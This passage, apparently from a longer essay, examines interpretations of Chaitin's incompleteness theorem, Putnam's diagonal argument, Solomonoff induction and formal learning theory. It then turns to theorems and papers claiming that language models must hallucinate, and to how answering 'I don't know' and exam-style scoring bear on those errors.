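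Chaitin's theorem is about sentences that *assert* that a string has high complexity. In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Raatikainen (1998) traces the mistake to a confusion between using an expression and mentioning it. He borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine: the city of Boston has some 800,000 inhabitants, but the word "Boston" has six letters.

Chaitin encouraged the misreading. He wrote in 1974 that, in some circumstances, axioms containing fewer than t bits of information can't yield theorems containing t bits. He later said he would like to conclude that a twenty-pound theorem can't follow from ten pounds of axioms. In 1992 he conceded that any axioms with infinitely many theorems yield arbitrarily complex ones. He proposed instead that nobody can prove a theorem substantially more complex than the axioms and also know that it is more complex. He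 then offered a version he considered unobjectionable, that axioms of complexity N can't yield a theorem asserting that a specific object has complexity substantially greater than N. Salehi points out that this version just restates the incompleteness theorem.

Part of the metaphor is right. Suppose a consistent theory proves that some object with a short definition is equal to a particular string s. A program can then find s by searching for that proof, so K(s) can't be much greater than the complexity of the theory and the definition together. So if an object has a short definition but a very complex value, a simple theory can't prove what that value is. An agent may have to observe such a value to know it, and the theorem doesn't prevent that.

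### Complexity and the power of a theory

Chaitin also took the complexity of a theory's axioms as a measure of its power. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) explains that a true theory can't prove that any string's complexity exceeds the theory's own by more than a constant, which is the same for all theories. But this gives only an upper bound on the theory's limit L, and the smallest L that works may be much lower.

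van Lambalgen (1989), in *Algorithmic information theory*, argued that Chaitin's mathematics did not support his philosophical conclusions. He pointed to infinitely many theories of increasing strength between Peano arithmetic and ZF that all have the same smallest L. Raatikainen went further and argued that the smallest L has no connection with the complexity of the axioms. One can add long and complicated definitions to Robinson arithmetic until its axioms are as complex as one likes. The enlarged theory proves nothing new in the old vocabulary, so the smallest L stays where it was. One can also add a finite list of true statements that certain programs never halt. This can give Robinson arithmetic a larger L than second-order arithmetic, a theory strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, although the enlarged theory still proves hardly any mathematical results.

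Some of Raatikainen's other examples depend on unusual ways of numbering programs. He measures complexity by a program's position in the numbering instead of its length, and constructs a numbering in which the smallest L is zero for every sound theory from Robinson arithmetic to ZFC. With another numbering, a theory can prove that a number is vastly more complex than the theory's own axioms. He grants that these numberings are bizarre, but replies that no numbering is privileged. The example with the added definitions is more convincing because it works for any numbering.

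Raatikainen is right that the smallest L depends on which short programs the theory can settle, which reveals little about the rest of the mathematics it can prove. But he identifies this L with the first program in the numbering that never halts but that the theory can't prove never halts. That isn't quite right, because a theory can sometimes prove that such a program will never print s without being able to prove that it runs forever.

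Calude and Jürgensen (2005), in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, tried to rescue Chaitin's principle by subtracting a sentence's length from its complexity. Salehi showed that this fails too. If a sentence S scores very high on their measure, then "if 0 ≠ 0, then S" also scores high, because it is only slightly longer and about as complex. The principle implies that theories with lower scores can't prove this second sentence, but every theory proves it because it is a logical truth. Salehi also constructed other measures that obey the principle, and proved that, for ordinary first-order logic, no program can compute one that gives different values to theories with different consequences.

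### The halting probability

Chaitin's number Ω has a short definition, but its digits are too complex for any one theory to work out. The definition uses self-delimiting programs, which the machine reads one bit at a time. Each program determines where it ends, so no program is the beginning of another. Ω is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all such programs p that halt, where |p| is the length of p in bits. It is the probability that the machine halts if a coin toss supplies each bit it reads. Salehi objects to the usual name "halting probability" because Ω is not the chance that a program drawn at random from the set of all programs halts.

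The first n binary digits of Ω would be enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. A procedure could run all programs in parallel, adding 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program p halts, until the total reaches the number given by those digits. Any programs that halt later add less than 2^(−n) altogether, so each of them must be longer than n bits. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is short, so a modest number of digits would settle the conjecture. However, no computable function of n bounds how long the procedure would take.

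A sound theory can settle only finitely many digits of Ω, at most the theory's own complexity plus a constant, wherever in the expansion those digits are. For some machines, it may be possible to prove the first few digits by settling whether short programs halt, one at a time, as the bbchallenge volunteers did for five-state machines. But Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC can't settle a single digit of Ω, provided that ZFC's theorems about arithmetic are true. Calude (2002), in *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, proved that any universal machine has the same halting probability as another universal machine for which ZFC can settle at most the initial block of 1s. What ZFC can prove about the digits of such a number therefore depends on which machine is used to define it.

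For each digit, as for S(215), some program prints it, and a theory with the right additional axiom proves its value. Chaitin nevertheless describes such facts as "true for no reason", because no principles simpler than the facts imply them. Raatikainen, in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, replied that many simple theorems follow only from axioms more complex than the theorems themselves. It would be preposterous to call those theorems true for no reason.

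Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic information theory and undecidability*, also argued that calling the result about Ω the strongest possible incompleteness theorem is an exaggeration. The arithmetical hierarchy supports this view. Ω is limit computable because the running total above converges to it, but some harder problems, such as whether a program halts on every input, are not limit computable.

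Gödel's theorems and the results on the halting problem and Ω limit what can follow from a given set of axioms. They don't imply that anything in the world lacks a mathematical description, and Ω itself has an exact one. *Thinking Softly with Incomputability* (Webb, 2026) goes further than these results when it concludes from them that the world, including learning and education, "cannot be reduced to mathematics".

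### Knowing data and knowing its shortest description

An agent can know its data completely despite Chaitin's theorem. It can store a million-bit string and answer any question about a particular bit. It may also discover a 500-bit program that prints the whole string, and prove this by running it. It can tell which of two descriptions is shorter. But if the string's shortest description is longer than L bits, a theory with limit L can't prove that no description of L bits or fewer exists, so it can't prove that any description is the shortest.

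Even without a proof, there can be excellent evidence that a string has no short description. The chance that a million coin tosses produce a string with a complexity of 100,000 or less is below 2^(−899,999). Someone who has tossed the coin can therefore be practically certain that the string's complexity is above 100,000, although, as *Around Kolmogorov complexity* observes, formal arithmetic and set theory can't prove it. One could add the statement as an axiom, but Shen proved that axioms obtained this way don't help to prove interesting new theorems. This confidence depends on knowing where the string came from. Someone who finds the same million bits on a disk, with no record of the coin tosses, can't rule out that a short program generated them.

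## Whether one method can learn every computable world

An agent can predict its data well without knowing the shortest program that produces them. Anyone who has watched 010101... for a while will expect it to go on, without needing a proof about Kolmogorov complexity. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no single computable method can find every pattern that a program can produce. A year later, Solomonoff published a method that finds them all, but no program can carry it out.

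The usual setting is a sequence of bits that arrive one at a time. Before each bit, a predictor p assigns probabilities to 0 and 1 that add up to 1. This setting is broad because bits can encode any stream of observations. A sequence is computable if some program, given any n, outputs the nth bit. A predictor learns a sequence if the probabilities it gives to the bits that arrive converge to 1, however bad its early predictions were.

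Some processes involve chance, such as a coin that lands heads two times in three. A computable measure describes such a process with a program that calculates the probability of every finite string. A predictor can't be certain of the next outcome, so it learns the process if its probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. A computable sequence is the special case in which the measure gives all the probability to one sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls a predictor that learns every computable measure "universally reliable".

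### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define by logical means how strongly a body of evidence confirms a prediction. Putnam treated such a definition as the design for a learning machine and set two conditions for it:

1. The method learns every computable sequence.
2. The method is itself computable.

Putnam argued for the first condition because he thought scientists would eventually notice any computable pattern, so an adequate reconstruction of their reasoning must do so too. The second condition reflects the idea that a procedure is not a method if nobody could follow it, even with unlimited time and paper. Putnam's own version of the second condition was weaker, requiring only a way to compute how many more confirming observations would raise the probability of the next one above 1/2 (Sterkenburg 2018, *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the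 Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*).

No method meets both conditions. Let p be any computable predictor, and build a sequence as follows. At each step, run p on the bits so far and choose as the next bit one to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2. There is always such a bit, and if both qualify, choose 0. The sequence is computable because p is. But p never gives the bit that arrives a probability above 1/2, so its probabilities don't converge to 1, and p doesn't learn the sequence. (If p can only calculate its probabilities to any desired precision, choosing a bit with a probability below 0.51 works equally well.)

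Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After t bits, of which k were 1s, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(t + 2) that the next bit is 1. At the start both bits have probability 1/2, so the sequence begins with 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next bit is 1, which makes the probabilities equal again. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is therefore 010101..., which the two-line Turing machine described earlier prints.

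Log loss measures how bad predictions are. If a predictor gave probability q to the bit that arrived, its loss is −log₂ q bits, which is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 for 1/2 and 2 for 1/4. On the sequence built to defeat it, p loses at least 1 bit at every step, so at least 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps. A predictor that always gave probability 1/2 would lose exactly 1,000 bits, so p does no better than that, even though the sequence has no randomness in it. Another predictor, which contains a copy of p and the instructions for building the sequence, can calculate each bit in advance and loses nothing.

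Carnap replied that he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. One of Putnam's examples was the law that the objects in the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take it seriously. Restricting the aim can avoid the theorem, but the method is then no longer meant to find every computable pattern.

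Putnam believed that a different kind of method could satisfy both conditions. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and the method uses the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the method eventually adopts it for good. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour objected in 1994 that the method depends on outside proposals. To cover every computable sequence, the proposals would have to include every computable hypothesis, and no program can list exactly those. If Putnam's method may use an uncomputable source of hypotheses, Carnap's may too. Sterkenburg concludes that neither approach has the advantage. Each is a recipe for building methods. For every computable sequence, each recipe yields some computable method that learns it, but no single computable method learns them all.

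### The universal mixture

A mixture combines many predictors into one. Take a list of measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and give each a positive weight w(i), with weights that add up to at most 1. The mixture gives a string x the probability

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + ...

Its probability that a 1 comes next is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. This is the same as treating the weights as prior probabilities and updating them by Bayes' rule.

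Suppose the list contains "all zeros" with weight 1/2, "010101..." with weight 1/4 and a fair coin with weight 1/4. The mixture assigns probability 7/8 to a first 0. If the first bit is 0, the probability of another 0 is 9/14, because the alternating sequence is still possible and has a 1 next. A second 0 rules that sequence out, and the probability of a third rises to 17/18.

The mixture never does much worse than any predictor on the list. A predictor's total loss on x is −log₂ of the probability it gives to x, because the probabilities of successive bits multiply. Since w(i)μᵢ(x) is one of the terms in the sum that defines ξ(x), ξ(x) is at least that large, so the mixture's total loss exceeds that of μᵢ by at most −log₂ w(i) bits. This difference is called the regret, and the bound on it holds for every sequence and every length. For a hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−20), about one in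 a million, the regret is at most 20 bits. If that hypothesis predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, the mixture can assign a probability of 1/2 or less to the actual next bit at most 20 times, though the bound doesn't determine when.

There are only as many computable measures as programs, so a list of all of them exists. A mixture over this list is universally reliable but not computable. If a program could produce the list, one could choose simple weights and compute the mixture, which would meet both of Putnam's conditions.

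If a program can produce a list of predictors, the mixture over that list is computable, so Putnam's construction applies to it. The mixture loses at least 1,000 bits in the first 1,000 steps of the sequence built against it. By the regret bound, a predictor with a weight of 2^(−20) loses at least 980 bits on the same steps. So no predictor on the list does much better on this sequence than coin tossing, although another program can calculate every bit of it.

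The regret bound also suggests a different defense of the universal mixture, which doesn't assume that the world is computable. Nobody knows that it is, and the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". If people and machines can use only computable predictors, the items on the list can be all the methods that anyone could use, rather than hypotheses about the world. The mixture then does about as well as any of them on every sequence, including uncomputable ones. Hans Reichenbach had hoped to justify induction similarly, by showing that it succeeds whenever any method does. But the mixture itself isn't computable, so by the same standard nobody could use it.

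### Solomonoff and Levin's reply

Solomonoff proposed enlarging the class of measures until it contains its own mixture, and Leonid Levin made the proposal mathematically exact around 1970. Logicians had already enlarged the class of functions in a similar way. A language like Coq, in which every program halts, leaves out some computable functions, but a language that also allows programs that run forever can include them all, along with a universal program that runs any of the others.

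For prediction, probabilities can come from a machine that reads coin tosses and prints bits it can't erase. The machine might print 0110 and then compute forever without printing anything more, so the probability that its output begins with 0110 can exceed the probabilities of 01100 and 01101 together. The difference is the chance that the output stops at 0110. A function that allows for such losses is called a semi-measure, and it is semi-computable if a program can produce lower bounds that rise towards the true value. Machines of this kind generate exactly the semi-computable semi-measures.

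The Solomonoff prior M comes from a universal machine of this kind. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Equivalently, it is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over every input p that makes the output begin with x when no shorter beginning of p does. Strings with short programs therefore get high probabilities. M is also a mixture over all semi-computable semi-measures, so the regret bound applies to it. M is itself semi-computable, because running all the programs in parallel gives rising lower bounds, as it does for Ω. M therefore belongs to the class over which it is optimal, and the diagonal argument no longer seems to apply.

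Sterkenburg points out that a predictor uses the ratio M(x1)/M(x) rather than M(x) itself, and this ratio is not semi-computable. Lower bounds on the numerator and denominator both keep rising, so estimates of the ratio can go up and down.

A variant of Putnam's argument shows that no cleverer approximation gets around this. Suppose a program could produce rising lower bounds on the probabilities M gives to the next bit. We could then check ever longer strings of 1s until the program confirmed, for one of them, that the probability of another 1 is above 1/2. Such a string must exist because M learns the sequence of all 1s. We could put a 0 after it, add 1s in the same way until the program again confirmed a probability above 1/2, add another 0, and continue forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would infinitely often give the wrong bit a probability above 1/2. Since M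 learns every computable sequence, the program can't exist.

The ratio is still limit computable, so one could count all limit-computable predictors as possible methods. But then the original diagonal argument applies again with a halting oracle, so for every limit-computable predictor there is a limit-computable sequence it doesn't learn. Sterkenburg shows that the same problem arises at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

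A limit-computable predictor is also difficult to use, because someone who has to announce a prediction must at some point stop improving the estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, so Putnam's theorem applies to it. If no program can decide this, the method is no more usable than before.

### How uncomputable the versions are

Whether the probabilities are limit computable depends on how one deals with the missing probability in M. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares four versions. The first is M itself. The second is normalised M, which rescales the probabilities of the two possible next bits so that they add up to 1. The third, called the measure mixture, removes the contributions of all programs whose output stops, and the fourth is the normalised measure mixture.

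| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior M | Semi-computable | Limit computable |
| M, normalised | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| Measure mixture | Not limit computable | Limit computable only with a halting oracle |
| Measure mixture, normalised | Limit computable only with a halting oracle | Limit computable only with a halting oracle |

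None of these is computable. The negative results for the measure mixture hold for particular universal machines that Leike and Hutter constructed for the purpose. The measure mixture counts only programs that describe an endless sequence, which may make it seem the more natural choice. Identifying those programs, however, requires determining whether a program goes on printing forever, which is harder than the halting problem.

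Leike and Hutter hold that a theoretical ideal is useless unless an ordinary machine can approximate it, so it must at least be limit computable. Both versions of M are limit computable, but the measure mixture is not.

### An ideal to approximate

Defenders of Solomonoff induction don't claim that anyone can run it. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". The case for it includes fast learning as well as eventual success. Leike and Hutter cite a result that, if a predictor who knew the true computable measure would make E errors, Solomonoff induction is expected to make only E + O(√E), so the excess grows no faster than the square root of E. Defenders can also use Putnam's theorem to support their case. Jaakko Hintikka observed in 1965 that any strategy that is optimal in Putnam's sense must be uncomputable, so it is hardly fair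 to hold uncomputability against one candidate.

Sterkenburg grants that people can approximate M, for instance by limiting the number of computing steps, but doubts that advising them to do so is useful. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine and choose a limit so that the predictor counts as an approximation to that machine's M. Researchers will therefore be approximating some version of M whatever methods they develop. Every computable approximation also loses universal reliability, the property that was supposed to make M the standard. Sterkenburg thinks this leaves little more than the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

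Some researchers have used the ideal to explain why neural networks work. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a common compression method can describe briefly, and noted a similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting, but takes it as evidence only of a bias towards one particular kind of simplicity. The finding would help to explain the networks' success only together with evidence that real data have that kind of simplicity.

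The criticism of the name "approximation" is convincing. But a computable mixture still has the regret bound for every predictor it contains, and it can contain a very large class of them. One could include every program that predicts the next bit within t² steps after seeing t bits, replacing its answer with 1/2 if it runs over time. The mixture is slow but computable, and it learns any sequence that some predictor in the class learns with a finite total loss. Putnam's theorem implies that the mixture will fail to learn some computable sequences, and by the argument about the 980 bits, every predictor in the class fails to learn them too.

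### Neth's dilemma

The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of universal machine, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of language. On an ordinary machine, ten 0s make another 0 likely. On a suitably odd machine, the shortest programs that print ten 0s go on to print 1s, so M predicts a 1. The usual reply is that this difference disappears as data accumulate. Each Solomonoff prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, the two priors' predictions then converge with probability 1 under either prior, although there are sequences on which they don't converge.

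Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this reply conflicts with using computable approximations. By Putnam's argument, every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can exclude different sequences, so they are not guaranteed to converge with each other. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that a measure which gives positive probability to something the other excludes must also give positive probability to polarisation, in which the same evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement about some event.

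A crude example shows how this can happen. One predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Another starts with a probability of 1/2 that the bits are fair coin tosses and 1/2 that they are all 0. If only 0s arrive, the second predictor's probability that no 1 will ever come rises toward 1, while the first predictor's stays at 0.

So defenders of Solomonoff induction who rely on convergence have to use priors that nobody can compute. If they rely on approximations instead, they have to justify their choice of machine and approximation without appealing to convergence. One could require all approximations to exclude the same events. Two agents could achieve this by each adopting a mixture of both their predictors, possibly with different weights. Their predictions would then converge with probability 1, but both agents would rule out the same computable sequences. Neth objects that agreeing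 to do this in advance is what Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid.

Another possible answer is that the agent's real prior is M, and the approximations are only tools for calculating with it. Neth replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. This reply assumes something about physics, or about what it takes to have a prior, that the mathematics doesn't establish. But it is hard to see how a digital computer without uncomputable input could have M as its prior if a computable prior accounts for everything it does.

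The dilemma doesn't show that any two actual approximations will disagree. If both include a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly, the regret bound ensures that both learn it.

### Learning without knowing that one has learned

Putnam's first condition is already lenient, since it allows any finite number of bad predictions and doesn't require the method to indicate when it has succeeded. Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, studies this kind of success. *Formal Learning Theory*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of the Sciences of Learning, illustrates it with a game. One player secretly chooses a finite set of whole numbers, say {7, 8, 9}, and reads out its members in any order, with repetitions, such as 7, 7, 9, 9, 7, 8, 8, 7 and so on. The other player guesses the set after each number. A good strategy is to guess the set of numbers heard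 so far. Here the guess is right from the sixth number onwards and never changes again, but the guesser can't tell that it is final, because a 10 might still come.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) makes the same point about ravens. Someone who believes that all ravens are black until a raven of another colour turns up will end with the right answer about the observed ravens, whatever colour they are. A sceptic who refuses to generalise will never reach the right answer if they are all black. The article borrows William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when science has found the truth.

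An inquirer can sometimes reach the truth in this way even though no observation could refute either hypothesis. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Any finite number of black swans might be exceptions to the first hypothesis. But someone who switches hypotheses whenever more than 70% of the swans observed so far have the other colour will eventually settle on the right one.

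Putnam applied the same idea to computation in *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski* (1965). The limit-computable questions, such as whether a given program halts, are those a machine can eventually answer correctly if it may change its answer finitely many times.

The uncertainty in the two cases has different sources. A halting oracle would tell the inquirer at once whether a program's latest "no" is final. It would not help the ornithologist, because the observations so far don't determine whether the next raven will be white, however much computing power is available.

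Some learning problems are impossible for the same reason. Gold proved in 1967 that no strategy, computable or not, always succeeds in the guessing game if the hidden set can be any finite set or the set of all whole numbers. Suppose a strategy succeeds for every finite set. The other player can then repeat 0 until the guess is {0}, alternate between 0 and 1 until the guess is {0, 1}, and keep adding numbers in this way. Every whole number eventually appears, so the correct answer is the set of all whole numbers, but the guess changes infinitely often and never settles.

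Learning every computable sequence is different, because the obstacle is the requirement that the predictor be computable. No computable predictor can learn them all, even if it may revise its guess any number of times, but an uncomputable one such as M can.

### When uncomputable details matter

Requiring the learner to be computable can matter even for a narrow class of patterns. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) describes an example due to Agarwal and colleagues. For each whole number i, the class contains a pattern that marks the number 2i, and also marks 2i + 1 if and only if the ith program halts when given i as input. Each pattern marks at most two numbers, so each is computable. The learner sees randomly drawn numbers, each labelled as marked or unmarked, and must produce a program for a pattern that is nearly always right on new draws.

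No computable learner succeeds if its answer has to be a pattern from the class, because after seeing that 2i is marked, it would have to determine whether the ith program halts. But a computable learner can succeed if it may give other answers, such as marking only the numbers it has seen marked. If 2i + 1 comes up often, the learner will have seen whether it is marked, and if it hardly ever comes up, a mistake about it has almost no effect on accuracy. The learner can therefore predict well without ever finding out whether the program halts. Allowing other answers isn't always enough, though. Sterkenburg proved that there is another class that an uncomputable learner can learn but that no computable learner can learn if the learner must answer on all possible samples, whatever form its answers take.

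### Whether the diagonal sequence could turn up

Putnam's sequence depends on the predictor. An agent would meet it only if something in the environment produced, at every step, the bit that the agent considers no more likely than the other. An opponent with the agent's program and enough computing power could do this, but the theorem gives no reason to think that planets, ravens or stock prices do.

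The theorem also doesn't make any computable world unlearnable. For each computable sequence, there is a predictor that has the sequence's program built in and is right from the first bit. Nobody can choose that predictor without already knowing the sequence, but many less specialised predictors will also learn the sequence, including every computable mixture that gives the sequence's program a positive weight. An agent has to start with assumptions that favour some computable patterns over others. Putnam's proof doesn't settle whether those assumptions suit the agent's world, which is an empirical question. If the world is not computable, which is a question for physics, even a predictor that could learn every computable sequence may fail in it.

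## The proof that language models must sometimes be wrong

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and the text a user enters is the prompt. Researchers call fluent but false answers from a chatbot hallucinations. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved a theorem about such errors in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using a diagonal argument closely related to Putnam's. They concluded that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world", whatever the model's design, training data or prompts.

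### A truth function made from the models' answers

Xu and colleagues avoid the question of what makes a sentence true by working in a "formal world", where a ground-truth function f assigns exactly one correct output to every prompt. A model is a computable function that gives an output for every prompt. It is trained in stages, and at stage j it has seen the first j prompts with their correct outputs. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage, its output differs from f's on at least one of the infinitely many prompts.

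The first theorem applies to any list of models that a program can produce. One such list covers every program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the prompt's length, and Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in this class. The proof uses a table with a row for each model at each training stage and a column for each prompt. The function f sets the correct output for the nth prompt to differ from the nth row's output for that prompt, so every row contains an error.

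Here is a made-up corner of such a table. The answers on the diagonal are in bold, and the first truth function adds 1 to each of them.

| | "2 + 2 = ?" | "3 + 3 = ?" | "4 + 4 = ?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 6 | 8 |
| Model B | 4 | **6** | 9 |
| Model C | 5 | 6 | **8** |
| Truth function, first theorem | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Truth function, stronger theorem | 5 | 7 | 10 |

In the stronger theorem, every listed model errs on infinitely many prompts. The correct output for the nth prompt now differs from the outputs that the first n models give for that prompt. In the table, it is one more than the largest of those outputs. Model A is therefore wrong on every prompt, Model B on every prompt from the second onwards, and Model C on every prompt from the third onwards.

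The function f depends on the models' answers, which in turn depend on training examples taken from f. Xu and colleagues avoid circularity by numbering the rows so that the model in row n has seen fewer than n examples. One can therefore work out f one prompt at a time, and the guaranteed errors are always on prompts that the model hasn't seen in training.

No program can list exactly the computable functions that always finish, so for computable models in general Xu and colleagues apply the theorem to one model at a time, and each model may need a different truth function. They also prove a version about orderings, such as a ranking of films. Each time the model has learned how the items so far compare, it predicts how the next two compare, and they define the ordering to put those two the other way round. The ordering is computable, yet the model gets all of these predictions wrong.

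### The constructed truth and the actual truth

Model A does its sums correctly and is wrong only because f makes 5 the correct answer to "2 + 2 = ?", which also makes Model C right. The function only has to differ from the models, and doesn't have to agree with arithmetic or geography. The theorem is that for every such list of models there is some truth function on which they all err, which doesn't imply that they err about the actual world.

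Xu and colleagues bridge this gap by assuming that the formal world is part of the real world. But the proof covers only the truth functions it constructs, and it gives no reason to think that the real one is among them. The theorem does answer another of their questions by showing that no single training procedure can work for every possible truth function. However, they also prove that if the truth function comes from a list that a program can produce, some model learns it perfectly from finitely many examples. Like Putnam's method, the model can adopt the first function on the list that fits the examples so far.

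The experiments add little support for the theorem. Xu and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of GPT-4, and none could list all 128 seven-letter strings of a's and b's. They relate this to how the number of strings doubles with each extra letter, which means a program within their limit on running time can't list them all for every length. That limit doesn't explain a failure on a list of 896 letters. The models also failed to return the fifth character of 256-character strings, which Xu and colleagues give as an example of a task that models can learn. They suspect that the training data had gaps or that the models fall short of what is theoretically possible.

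### How probable the errors are

A common reply is that infinitely many errors may still be a vanishing share of all prompts. This reply fails against the stronger theorem if every prompt counts equally, because the model in row n is wrong on all but finitely many of them. But users enter some prompts more often than others, so errors can still be rare in use. Suppose the first prompt on the list has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The model in row 21 is wrong on every prompt from the 21st onwards, but those prompts together have a probability of about one in a million, and the model could be right on all the others.

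Deployed models accept only prompts up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a lookup table could in principle answer all of them correctly.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) turned the point about probability into a theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They allow each prompt a set of acceptable outputs instead of a single correct one. If a prompt asks whether the continuum hypothesis is true, for example, the set can include the answer that ZFC neither proves nor refutes it.

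The negative result has a stronger form, in which *every* computable model errs infinitely often on the same assignment of acceptable outputs. The construction is the same as before, but it uses a list of all computable models, which exists although no program can produce it. The assignment is uncomputable, because a program that computed it would itself be a model that never errs.

Their positive theorem holds for every assignment of acceptable outputs, including that one, as long as each prompt has at least one. Some training method makes the probability of an error as small as one likes, with as much confidence as one likes, under three conditions:

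1. The training prompts are independent draws from the same probability distribution as the prompts that users will enter later.
2. Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
3. There is enough training data.

To fix the necessary amount of data in advance, without knowing the distribution, one also needs a bound on how often long prompts occur.

The method in the proof just stores every training prompt with its answer and returns a blank for any other prompt. With enough examples, it will have stored answers to almost everything users are likely to ask. The number needed can be enormous, because an alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 5 × 10^147 prompts of 100 characters. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the method, but they prove that no other method avoids the need for a very large sample in the worst case. If the sample is too small, there is always some assignment of answers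 to prompts and some distribution of prompts for which the expected probability of an error is at least 1/2. Doing better requires assumptions about how language or the world is structured.

So the theorem shows that the diagonal argument sets no positive minimum for the error rate, but it is not evidence that real models can reach a negligible rate with the data available. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault. This correctly answers the diagonal argument, but it offers no reassurance when the first condition fails, for instance when someone searches for prompts that make a model err instead of drawing them from the training distribution.

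### Answering "I don't know"

In the formal world, each prompt has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" is an error unless f assigns that output to the prompt. Xu and colleagues don't apply this definition consistently. They also write that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and in one experiment they counted a model as successful if it answered "unknown" throughout.

If only false answers count as errors, the diagonal argument works only if the model answers at least one question it hasn't seen in training, so that f can contradict the answer. The memorising method leaves all such questions blank. If a blank means "I don't know", the method never gives an unacceptable answer, however little data it has, provided that its training answers are acceptable. It is useless for new questions, but some other systems can answer them without error. The checkers for five-state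 Turing machines, for example, avoided errors by returning "unknown" whenever they found no proof.

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as cases in which a model confidently gives an untrue answer, so abstaining doesn't count. The post summarises a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which compares language models to students who guess in hard exams. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is the better strategy, because even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

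Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proposed giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, for example, guessing scores better on average than admitting uncertainty only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

Scoring explains why models guess, but the errors begin earlier, in the first phase of training, when a model learns to imitate the distribution of its texts. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations in this phase to a failure to tell valid statements from invalid ones, and prove that such errors arise even if the training texts contain no mistakes. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had already derived a statistical lower bound on the rate of false statements. These arguments concern ordinary facts that the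 training data don't settle. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which three popular models all gave the wrong title for Kalai's dissertation. No limit on computation explains this mistake, because a single line in a database would have been enough to answer correctly.

Better scoring removes a reason to guess, but a model may still be confident and wrong. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis et al., 2024) shows when a system can abstain whenever it should on mathematically defined questions. The paper calls a system trustworthy if it either answers correctly or says "I don't know". A trustworthy system can answer exactly the questions in a given set if a program can decide which questions belong to the set and one algorithm answers all of them correctly. The system first checks whether a question belongs and then either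 runs the algorithm or abstains. Both conditions are also necessary. Given a trustworthy system that always finishes, one can decide whether a question is in its set by running the system and seeing whether it abstains.

The first condition is weaker if the user can choose how long the system runs before it times out. The set then only has to be semi-decidable, like the set of programs that halt.

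The paradox in the title concerns systems that treat equivalent questions alike. For certain problems, a system can correctly answer one wording of each, but any system that always answers and tries to handle every equivalent wording will make mistakes. For example, "Is 0 equal to 0?" is easy, but if program A never halts, the question is equivalent to "Is x equal to 0, where x is 1 if A halts and 0 otherwise?". A system that answered all questions of the second kind correctly would decide the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy system that reasons consistently must be able to say "I don't know".

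### Claims about deployed models

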